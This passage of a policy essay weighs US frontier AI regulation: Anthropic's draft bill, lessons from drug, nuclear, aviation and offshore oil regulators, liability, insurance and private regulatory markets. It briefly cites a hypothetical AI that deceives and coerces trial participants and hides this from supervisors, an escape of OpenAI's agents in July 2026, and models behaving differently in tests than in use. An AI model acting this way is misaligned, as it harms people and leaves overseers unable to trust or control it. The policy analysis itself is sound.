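In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that officials could abuse a blocking power, especially by threatening to use it. He still thinks the government must be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing about it, since some AI disasters would be permanent. He would rather the government issue a formal order that a company could quickly challenge than improvise, as it did in the June shutdown. He thinks Anthropic fears rules being enforced against it more than it fears a government too weak to enforce them against everyone. Hashim also traces Anthropic's draft bill to the company's treatment by a "capricious executive branch".

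That explanation does not fully account for Anthropic's record. The company already preferred courts to agencies in its 2024 letters about SB 1047, long before its quarrel with Trump. In June 2026, months after that quarrel began, it publicly asked for more federal power to block models than existing law or any bill in Congress provided. The treatment it received may have affected the details of the draft more than the company's general outlook.

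At first Anthropic defended the bill. A spokesperson told Politico that it represented the June framework and contained "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That claim was hard to reconcile with the missing standards for evaluators and with the framework's condition that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework.

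Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, gave a fuller reply a few days later, which Mowshowitz reprints. He conceded that the preemption language needed changing and said that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He said the harm thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

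Cimino conceded less on blocking. He wanted courts to act quickly, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical hazards, but thought the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need a meaningful legal test. Mowshowitz replied that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, and that even for those, officials can get a temporary court order without warning the employer. Their positions are closer than the argument suggests, because letting a judge halt a model within hours, on limited evidence and for a few days, would give Mowshowitz much of the speed he wants and Anthropic most of the protection it wants.

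In early December Amodei said that the draft had gone too far on state laws and that he hadn't read it. If he hadn't read it, the draft is weak evidence of what he personally wants. It is still good evidence of how Anthropic acts in Washington, because the company gave it to congressional staff as a model for a law.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Conservative critics accuse Anthropic of wanting too much regulation. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". On this view, Anthropic wants rules it can meet more easily than its competitors can.

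Some of the plan fits that charge, since Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices. A waiting period that slowed every company equally would also keep them in their current order, which benefits whoever is ahead. But these measures would be just as useful to someone who sincerely feared self-improving AI.

The leaked draft doesn't fit the charge well. Audits with no standards would burden Anthropic's competitors as little as Anthropic, and a court that doesn't defer to Commerce would protect OpenAI just as much. If the draft reflects capture, it looks more like the corrosive kind, in which an industry weakens the rules for all its members. Sacks and Hashim could both be partly right if Anthropic wants duties for everyone and a government that struggles to enforce them.

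The next table gives some of what each motive would lead one to expect from Anthropic's lobbying.

| Subject | Sincere caution | Protection from government | Capture that shuts out rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Somebody other than the company licenses and assigns them | Their findings have little legal force | They must work as Anthropic's already do |
| Blocking orders | Fast, with court review soon afterwards | A court decides first | Easier to avoid for established companies |
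| State laws | They survive unless the federal law is stronger | States lose the power to suspend models | They disappear where they favour competitors |
| Cost | Anthropic accepts rules that cost it more than its rivals | Anthropic resists rules that officials could use against it | Anthropic seeks rules that cost its rivals more |

On blocking orders and state laws, the October draft matches the middle column best. The June framework and November outline look more like sincere caution, but Anthropic wrote them for the public, so the confidential October draft deserves more weight. It also matches Wei and colleagues' finding from interviews that companies often support regulation less in private than in public. Still, lobbyists often ask for what they think can pass, and Cimino said the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like.

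The "Cost" row is the most useful, because any of the three motives could lead Anthropic to support a rule that does it little harm. A better test would be a provision that hurts Anthropic in particular, such as an evaluator it can't choose or a waiting period that applies only to the company with the most capable model. If Anthropic lobbied privately for such a provision, capture would be a poor explanation. If it supported strict duties but kept asking for exemptions that only its own practices qualified for, Sacks's charge would become much stronger.

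The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic's split from Google and OpenAI shows that the largest companies don't all want the same rules, but not why. Both federal texts would probably override such a law, because both cover outside evaluation. Anthropic's promised revision should make its position clearer, since Cimino says the company wants states to have a role in this area.

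### After the midterms

None of the three proposals is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, which the House sent to two committees on 23 July. Anthropic's draft is a text for discussion, and Amodei's outline isn't yet a bill. If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire, and Obernolte and Trahan would have to introduce it again.

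The Democrats' victory in November should help supporters of stronger rules, and a bill that mainly overrides state laws is now less likely. But those supporters still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Republicans who want preemption can therefore still demand it in return for their support.

The election also leaves Trump in charge of the Commerce Department until January 2029. Democrats will have more say over the law but none over who enforces it, so they have the same reason as Anthropic to want a check on the commerce secretary. To make the FRONTIER Act safer to pass under a president they distrust, they could ask for faster court review of provisional orders, Senate approval of the under secretary, or an expiry date for preemption. An expiry date in 2029 would also let the next president and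 Congress decide whether the states should get their powers back.

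## What the records of drug, nuclear, aviation and offshore oil regulators show

Nobody knows how an American AI agency would behave, so people on both sides point to existing agencies. In the earlier model, Ana and Ben would use records like these to estimate how likely a regulator is to be good and how much harm a bad one does. But each side can find support in the records of the same agencies.

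### Drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, and it is the usual model for AI licensing. Gary Marcus recommended something like it to the Senate in 2023. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release (Castro, *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, 2026). But in July the White House's departing AI adviser ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026).

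The FDA's most famous success is keeping thalidomide, a sleeping pill, off the American market. According to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, dozens of countries already allowed the drug when Kelsey, a new medical officer, received the application in 1960. Despite constant pressure from the company, she refused to approve it because the evidence of safety was inadequate. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. More than 10,000 affected children were born in 46 countries. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the American total at about 17, children whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad or as samples from doctors.

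The near disaster helped pass a 1962 law that made companies prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Critics of the FDA mostly attack this law. In 1973 Sam Peltzman estimated that it had cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16 (his method is explained in *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan 2021). The number of new drugs also fell by 54% relative to Britain, so a worldwide slowdown in drug discovery probably wasn't the main cause.

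Peltzman used the American Medical Association's drug evaluations to check whether the missing drugs were useless, in which case consumers would have lost nothing. He found that drugs rated ineffective had a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before. He concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their prescriptions.

Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue, in an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, that the 1962 law would have done little or nothing to prevent the thalidomide tragedy. Kelsey had already stopped the drug under the older safety law. Their argument is mostly right, but the new law also tightened control of experimental drugs, and samples from doctors had caused some of the American cases.

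Most proposals for licensing AI would have regulators check only whether a model is dangerous, so they are closer to the law Kelsey used than to the one Peltzman studied. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) would also have companies show that their AI products work, and Peltzman's findings challenge that requirement more directly.

Delay is the other common complaint. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it. The best evidence on delay comes from a 1992 law that charged drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that quicker access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. It estimated that patients lost at most about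 56,000 years of life to drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew as unsafe.

These figures suggest that the FDA had been too slow. The study compares a slow FDA with a faster one, so the figures aren't evidence that Americans would be better off with no review. Faster review also doesn't necessarily require lower standards. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2003 study in which approval times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 extra staff.

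Other critics think the FDA is too lenient. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, against the advice of its independent committee. A congressional inquiry found that FDA officials had worked too closely with the manufacturer.

Even some libertarians prefer the FDA's procedures to what AI companies faced in 2026. The Cato Institute calls FDA-style approval "deeply flawed" but says it at least offers due process and some predictability. Anthropic had neither when the government used export controls against its models in June.

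### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. It took over in 1975 from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. No member of the public is known to have died from radiation released by an American commercial reactor. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted, but most studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

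People who want strict AI rules often point to the nuclear industry. A former safety lead at OpenAI wants AI regulated like nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes official hazard levels for AI like those for nuclear facilities, and independent examiners inside companies, modelled partly on the oversight of nuclear plants.

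Critics reply that the NRC kept nuclear power safe by allowing almost no new reactors to be built. Only two reactors whose first permit applications went to the NRC have ever entered service, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024. In March 2026 the agency issued its first construction permit for a commercial reactor in about a decade (Farber, 2026, *What Happens When Trump is in Charge of Nuclear Reactor Safety?*). Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) blames excessive caution for holding back nuclear power and treats this as a warning about AI.

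Without those reactors, power companies burned more coal and gas. Our World in Data estimates, based on European plants, that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity and gas about 3, mostly from air pollution, compared with 0.03 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces roughly 8 terawatt-hours a year, so using one in place of coal would prevent about 200 deaths a year, but using one in place of gas would prevent only about 24.

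It is also unclear how many reactors the NRC prevented. ExchangeMonitor (2026) reports that Peter Bradford, a former commissioner, disputes that regulation is what makes nuclear power expensive. Vogtle's new reactors cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, and opened roughly seven years late. But they used a design that nobody had built in America before, and its supplier went bankrupt during construction. Cheap gas and slow growth in electricity demand also discouraged other companies from building reactors.

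### Aviation

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model for AI regulation. Aviation's safety record makes the model appealing. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. Worldwide, the risk of dying on a flight fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The FAA is responsible for only part of this improvement, because engines and navigation also got better and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes.

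The Boeing 737 MAX is the main evidence against the FAA. Boeing added software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted on the agency's behalf but were paid by Boeing. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA staff didn't know.

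A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the planes keep flying while Boeing changed the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing another 157 people. The FAA grounded the planes three days later, after China and the European Union had done so.

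The facts fit both a libertarian's conclusion that government approval gave passengers a false sense of security and a progressive's reply that the government had handed its job to the company. Castro makes a third criticism, that the FAA is slow, because safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years.

The slowness may have contributed to the failure. Boeing certified the MAX as a new version of a plane first approved in 1967, partly to avoid the cost and delay of designing a new plane and giving pilots extra training. An AI company would have a similar incentive to describe a new model as an update to one that officials had already approved.

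### Offshore oil

The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on one of those rigs, the Deepwater Horizon, killed 11 workers, and nearly five million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. Investigators found that the agency's staff had accepted meals and gifts from oil companies, and that inspectors had approved reports without properly reviewing them. *Regulatory Capture*, a blog post that applies the case to AI, calls the agency a textbook example of capture. The Obama administration abolished the agency and divided its work among three new ones.

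But it isn't clear how much the gifts contributed to the explosion. A presidential commission put most of the blame on the companies, and found that the agency also lacked the money, training and expertise to oversee deepwater drilling. In Carpenter and Moss's edited book on capture, Christopher Carrigan argues that politicians and the public had themselves wanted more offshore oil. An honest agency with the same staff and instructions might have missed the danger too.

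The commission also found that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Britain had taken offshore safety away from its energy department after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Differences in weather, reporting or types of work could account for some of the gap. Still, the comparison gives some reason to think that the American agency's failure was avoidable.

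### Why a record rarely settles the dispute

When a regulator prevents harm, usually nobody can name the people it saved. Thalidomide is an exception, because its sale in other countries showed what would have happened. People who die waiting for a good drug are just as hard to identify. The economist Alex Tabarrok says they lie in an "invisible graveyard", and Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) gives his argument that this biases decisions towards delay. Plane crashes, by contrast, are reported almost immediately.

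An invented example shows how much the judgment of a drug regulator depends on which deaths people count. Suppose companies develop 100 drugs. Ninety are good, and each would save 100 lives a year. The other ten are bad, and each would kill 4,000 people before doctors noticed and stopped prescribing it. A regulator blocks eight of the bad drugs, approves the other two by mistake, and approves all the good ones two years late.

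| What people count | Calculation | How the regulator looks |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from bad drugs it approved | 2 × 4,000 = 8,000 deaths | Careless |
| Deaths from delay | 90 × 100 × 2 = 18,000 deaths | Deadly |
| Deaths it prevented | 8 × 4,000 = 32,000 lives saved | Excellent |
| Deaths prevented minus deaths from delay | 32,000 − 18,000 = 14,000 lives saved | Good |

The 8,000 deaths in the first row don't count against the regulator in the last row, because they would have happened without the regulator too, but they are the deaths newspapers would report.

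Even the full calculation depends on a guess about what would have happened without the regulator. If doctors would have noticed each bad drug after 2,000 deaths, the regulator prevented only 16,000 deaths. The same decisions then caused 2,000 more deaths than they prevented. People who trust markets will tend to expect doctors to notice quickly, so their view of the regulator's record partly depends on the trust that the record is supposed to test.

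Researchers have trouble measuring this even for the FDA, which they have studied for decades. Forrest and colleagues looked for studies of what influences drug approvals besides clinical evidence. They found only 15, and 10 of those mainly measured how fast the FDA decided, which doesn't show whether it decided well. An AI regulator would be harder still to judge, because if no catastrophe happened, it might be unclear whether the regulator had prevented one or there had never been a danger.

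People also tend to choose their examples after they know how things turned out. Lindsey (2026) draws lessons for AI from one success, America's Meat Inspection Act, and one failure, Britain's Red Flag Acts, which restricted early motor vehicles. Another writer could choose two different laws and reach the opposite conclusion. The four regulators here aren't a fair sample either, because they are famous partly for their disasters and triumphs. A better study would start with a full list of agencies that approve products and judge them all by the same measure.

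### How AI differs from these industries

Asking why regulation worked or failed is more useful than counting successes. Regulation seems to work much better when people can measure failures and learn from frequent small accidents, the technology doesn't change too quickly, and there are experts who don't work for the companies.

| Industry | Measurable failure | Small accidents to learn from | Stable technology | Outside expertise |
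|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Good: trials count deaths and side effects | Many reports of side effects | An approved molecule stays the same | Universities, hospitals and doctors |
| Nuclear power | Good for individual parts, weaker for rare meltdowns | Many minor faults | Reactors run for decades | Universities and national laboratories |
| Aviation | Good | Many near misses and minor faults | Designs fly for decades, though software changes faster | Accident investigators, pilots and airlines |
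| Offshore oil | Good for wells and equipment, weaker for rare blowouts | Some leaks and injuries | Drilling moved quickly into deeper water | Mostly inside the companies |
| Frontier AI | Partial for misuse, poor for loss of control | A growing number, mostly found by companies | Models change within months | A small group, often with ties to companies |

On the last two conditions, AI is more like deepwater drilling than like drugs or aviation, which suggests that an agency could fall behind the companies even if its staff are honest.

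Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that the risks of AI are harder to measure than those of drugs. Drug regulators have decades of data on liver damage, so they know what to look for and can estimate how likely it is, while AI testers have to look for dangers nobody has seen before. A model that behaves well in tests may also behave differently in use. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, similarly doubt that AI tests can establish safety as crash tests do for cars.

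It is also hard to say what a regulator would be approving. A drug is one molecule, but customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools after its release, which may make it more dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, while a spy can steal an unreleased AI model, or the company's own staff can use it to build a stronger one. This difference matters even more for licensing, because a licence that applies only to release would miss both dangers.

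AI is in one respect easier to monitor than many industries, because only a few companies can afford the large training runs that inspectors would look for. But Carpenter and Ezell see a large gap in oversight. They count more than 60,000 government bank examiners in the United States, while METR has placed six people at Anthropic.

### Lessons that carry over to AI

The best-supported lesson is that an agency regulating an industry's safety should not also promote that industry or earn money from it. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission for this reason, and in 1996 it ended the FAA's duty to promote aviation. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Obama administration separated offshore safety regulation from leasing and revenue collection. The FRONTIER Act, however, would have the Commerce Department license AI evaluators and issue blocking orders, although the department's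 main job is to help American business. Separation isn't enough by itself, since the 737 MAX crashes happened more than 20 years after Congress changed the FAA's mission.

An agency that delegates work also needs people who can check it. The FAA relied on Boeing's engineers for knowledge about the plane that it lacked, and an outside AI evaluator will often rely on a developer in the same way. Hiring more independent evaluators would help only if the government had enough engineers to notice the evaluators' mistakes.

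Regulators have the most influence before a product goes on sale. AI Now argues that drug companies produce good evidence largely because they can't sell a drug without it. After approval, companies have less reason to hurry with further studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years later. AI companies might be similarly slow to keep promises to test a model after its release.

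Aviation's practice of learning from recoverable accidents should also carry over to AI, with some changes. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which can't punish them, and a separate safety board investigates crashes. A few states have incident-reporting laws for AI, but there is no equivalent of that board. Such a board could have investigated the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 without relying on the company's account. But somebody also has to act on the findings. After the first 737 MAX crash, the planes kept flying even though the FAA's analysis was alarming.

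An AI agency couldn't use the timetables of other safety regulators. Amodei says a typical drug candidate spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, and he worries that the FDA will delay medicines that AI helps to discover. He wants AI models themselves to face something like aviation rules, but a model would be obsolete long before even a two-year review ended. An AI agency would need to decide in weeks, so it would need more skilled staff for each decision than the FDA or the FAA has.

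Most of these agencies' good records also date from when they were more independent of the president than an AI agency could now expect to be. According to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in June 2025, and the White House now reviews all the agency's draft rules. ProPublica reports that one official said at a meeting, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." The agency lost 443 employees and gained 57 between January 2025 and February 2026.

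In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) calls for a new five-member AI commission, ideally an independent one. But he doubts that Congress can still make it independent, because the Supreme Court has recently rejected most limits on the president's ability to dismiss agency heads. He suggests that a president could publicly promise not to remove members without good cause, though no court could enforce the promise. Someone who trusts the NRC because of its first 50 years would therefore need a separate reason to trust an AI commission that the president controls.

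## Liability, insurance and licensed private regulators as compromises

People who distrust both a central AI agency and the AI companies have other options. Courts could make developers pay for the harm they cause, insurers could charge more for riskier models, or the government could license private regulators that compete for customers. Each proposal gives someone other than a central agency a large say in how careful a company must be. This could suit Ben, who expects an agency to fail, as well as progressives who want companies to pay for the damage they do but distrust the president who would run the agency.

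### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence rules, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. American courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of rubble from a dynamite blast hitting a passer-by and a pet tiger biting off a neighbour's hand.

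Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants strict liability for AI too. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he argues that courts could apply it more easily than negligence, which requires them to decide which precautions a reasonable developer would have taken in a field where experts disagree. Negligence rules also require only well-established precautions, so they give a company little reason to invent better ones. Under strict liability, a company that finds a new way to prevent accidents avoids the damages it would otherwise have paid.

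One objection to strict liability is that it could discourage useful work, because developers would pay for all the harm from AI while other people enjoyed many of the benefits. Weil replies that governments should subsidise the benefits instead of excusing companies from paying for harm. But officials would then have to decide which AI projects deserve subsidies, and libertarians doubt they can do this well.

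Lawmakers have recently shown little enthusiasm for liability. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that California's SB 53, unlike SB 1047, doesn't focus on it. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

### Harm that a company cannot pay for

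Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so a precaution that removed the danger would be worth up to that amount. But a developer worth $2 billion can't lose more than $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. It would reject a $50 million precaution, even though the precaution would prevent $100 million in expected harm.

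This is the judgment-proof problem, and strict liability doesn't solve it. If the possible harm rose to $100 billion, the developer's expected loss would still be $20 million. A richer company would have the same problem in a larger disaster. After a bad enough catastrophe, there might also be no working court to hear the case.

Weil proposes making companies pay for near misses, when they can still afford the damages. In his example, an AI system that runs a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would add that $2 billion as punitive damages, so each participant would receive another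 $20 million.

Those damages match the risk only if a system this dangerous almost always fails in a small way that leads to a lawsuit. If it does so only one time in ten, the company expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. A jury could multiply the damages by ten to correct for this, but the company might be unable to pay $20 billion. Weil accepts that his approach works poorly when smaller failures are unlikely to precede a catastrophe.

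Companies might also learn to prevent the small harms that serve as warnings without preventing the catastrophe, for example by training models to behave well in the situations that usually lead to lawsuits. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes this danger. He would therefore base damages largely on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the larger risk.

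The proposal also faces legal obstacles. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they hesitate to award many times the ordinary compensation. In the clinical trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. The proposal relies on events like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which harmed an outside company and could be a sign of much greater danger. But unless a court or legislature changed these rules, that company would probably struggle to recover much more than its own losses.

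Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. In the clinical trial case, estimates of 0.02% and 2% might be just as hard to disprove as 0.2%, and they would change the punitive damages to $200 million and $20 billion respectively. Weil answers that regulators have to make similar guesses before anyone has seen how the system fails. This is a good reply to people who prefer an agency, but it is less likely to persuade those who think neither juries nor officials can make such estimates.

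Liability does little about the race between companies. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI then rushed and caused an accident, Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable. A Chinese developer might also ignore an American judgment. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts this is feasible. People who mainly fear the Chinese government therefore have little reason to rely on American courts.

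### How insurers could price the risk

An insurer that expects a 1% chance each year of a $500 million claim has to charge $5 million a year plus its costs and profit. If better safeguards halved the chance, the premium could fall by about $2.5 million, so the developer would have a reason to adopt them if they cost less than that. The insurer would also have a reason to check that the safeguards worked, because it would pay the claim if they failed.

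Weil wants the law to require more insurance as models gain more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy its model until it found an insurer or persuaded investors to set aside enough money. This would reduce the judgment-proof problem because money for damages would be available before any accident. It would also give insurers much of the power of a licensing agency, though there would be several insurers. They would have more reason than an official to approve safe models, because an insurer loses a premium by turning one down and an official usually loses nothing.

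Compulsory insurance still depends on courts. Weil and Arnold (2025) warned the expert group that advised California after the veto of SB 1047 that insurance without liability probably wouldn't make companies bear the cost of their risks. Liability insurance pays what a developer owes to other people, so if a court wouldn't make the developer pay, the insurer wouldn't have to either.

Computer security gives some reason for optimism. In the 2010s, insurers were nervous about covering cyberattacks because they couldn't assess the risk. Tech Policy Press says their caution helped make safeguards such as multi-factor authentication standard. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) adds that cover became easier to buy as attacks became more frequent and insurers had more data.

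Insurers can't wait until they have similar data on AI catastrophes. Losses from AI may also occur all at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how a faulty AI vision system on a production line could turn one defective product into thousands of identical claims before anybody noticed.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 0.1% chance of a $10 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims, or $100 million, and the total won't vary hugely from year to year. If all the clients use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer now has a 0.1% chance each year of owing $100 billion. It would have to either keep an enormous reserve or become judgment-proof, like the developer in the earlier example. Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable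 to cover an AI catastrophe describes the same problem on a larger scale.

### The nuclear insurance pool

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power and passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act limits how much the industry must pay for an accident and makes reactor owners share much of the cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for an accident at one reactor.

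| Source of money | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Shared payments | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, at up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge on the shared payments | The same owners | Up to 5% more, for a total of about $16.3 billion |
| Anything further | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

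In return for the limit, owners take on all liability for damage to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Supporters value the act because victims can count on compensation. After the Three Mile Island accident, insurance adjusters advanced money for living expenses to families who had left the area, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer of cover.

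Critics call the limit on the American nuclear industry's liability a subsidy. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American industry would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar three-reactor accident. Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers should cover the remaining $42 billion or more.

The shared payments also have mixed effects on safety. If an accident cost $10 billion, every owner would pay $100 million for each of its reactors, even if it had done nothing wrong, so owners have a reason to watch each other. But the careless owner would pay no more per reactor than the others, although it would probably lose its reactor too.

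Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make reactors safe, so strict rules can make up for limited liability, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He wants developers to face the cost of the worst outcomes. A defender of the nuclear model could reply that a developer worth $2 billion already has limited liability in practice, and that a $16 billion pool would pay victims eight times as much. This argument is stronger for compensation than for safety, because a pool can't compensate anyone for extinction.

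### What insurers were offering in 2026

Ordinary business insurance policies used to cover many losses from AI simply because they didn't mention it. That began to change in January 2026, when ISO, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest of the three removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The other two remove narrower parts of the cover.

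State regulators have mostly let insurers use such exclusions. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an April 2026 report that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August. No state-licensed ("admitted") insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover. The number of records doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover, and in July it was still too early to know how widely insurers would use the new forms.

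Some insurers, however, are choosing to cover AI. EconoFact describes new policies written specifically for AI, though most cover only limited risks. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers have begun to state explicitly that their policies include AI, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions.

Most of these policies are for businesses that use AI. Frontier developers need far more cover and have trouble finding it. Insurance Journal (2025), summarising a *Financial Times* report, put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million, though one source said the true figure was much lower. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times that maximum, in a single copyright settlement. Both companies were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

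CSIS describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal" because they are refusing to cover AI risks instead of setting standards that companies could meet. If the law now required billions of dollars of cover, many developers probably couldn't buy it. The richest could set aside their own money, so the requirement might protect them from competitors, much as libertarians fear a licence would. Someone who thinks frontier AI is too dangerous to deploy might welcome the refusals, but insurers could also refuse to cover a fairly safe model because they had no data on it.

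### Private regulators that compete for customers

In a regulatory market, the government licenses private regulators, and companies must buy oversight from one of them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and returned to it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

Government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents. Private regulators would decide how to achieve them, for example by writing rules, building monitoring software or inspecting companies. They could compete on price and the convenience of their methods, but not by offering weaker protection, because government would check whether each one met the required results and could take away its licence.

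This division of work could appeal to people who want compulsory oversight but doubt officials' technical skill, because officials would measure results and leave the engineering to specialists. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark's work, also predicts that AI agents will greatly increase what a small private regulator can do. Several competing organisations might find better ways to use those agents than a single agency would.

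Licensing private regulators works best when harm is frequent enough to measure. Suppose one regulator allows a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe and another allows 1%. After five years, the worse one still has about a 95% chance of having had no catastrophe. Government couldn't tell them apart by results, so it would have to judge their methods, which requires the expertise that the system was supposed to make less necessary.

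Companies that can choose their private regulator could shop for a lenient one. A developer that loses $100 million for every month of delay would save $300 million by choosing a regulator that approves its model in one month instead of four. A strict regulator could lose all its customers before an accident showed that its strictness was justified. Government can prevent this only if it detects lenient regulators and is willing to close them, even when large companies depend on them.

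### California's SB 813

California's SB 813, by the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, originally combined private oversight with a change in liability. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have protected developers and users from almost all lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless they caused the harm intentionally. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying organisations.

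The committee warned of a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients. In one of its examples, a company uses a certified self-driving system despite noticing serious safety problems, and a pedestrian dies. The victim's family could not have sued the company or the developer.

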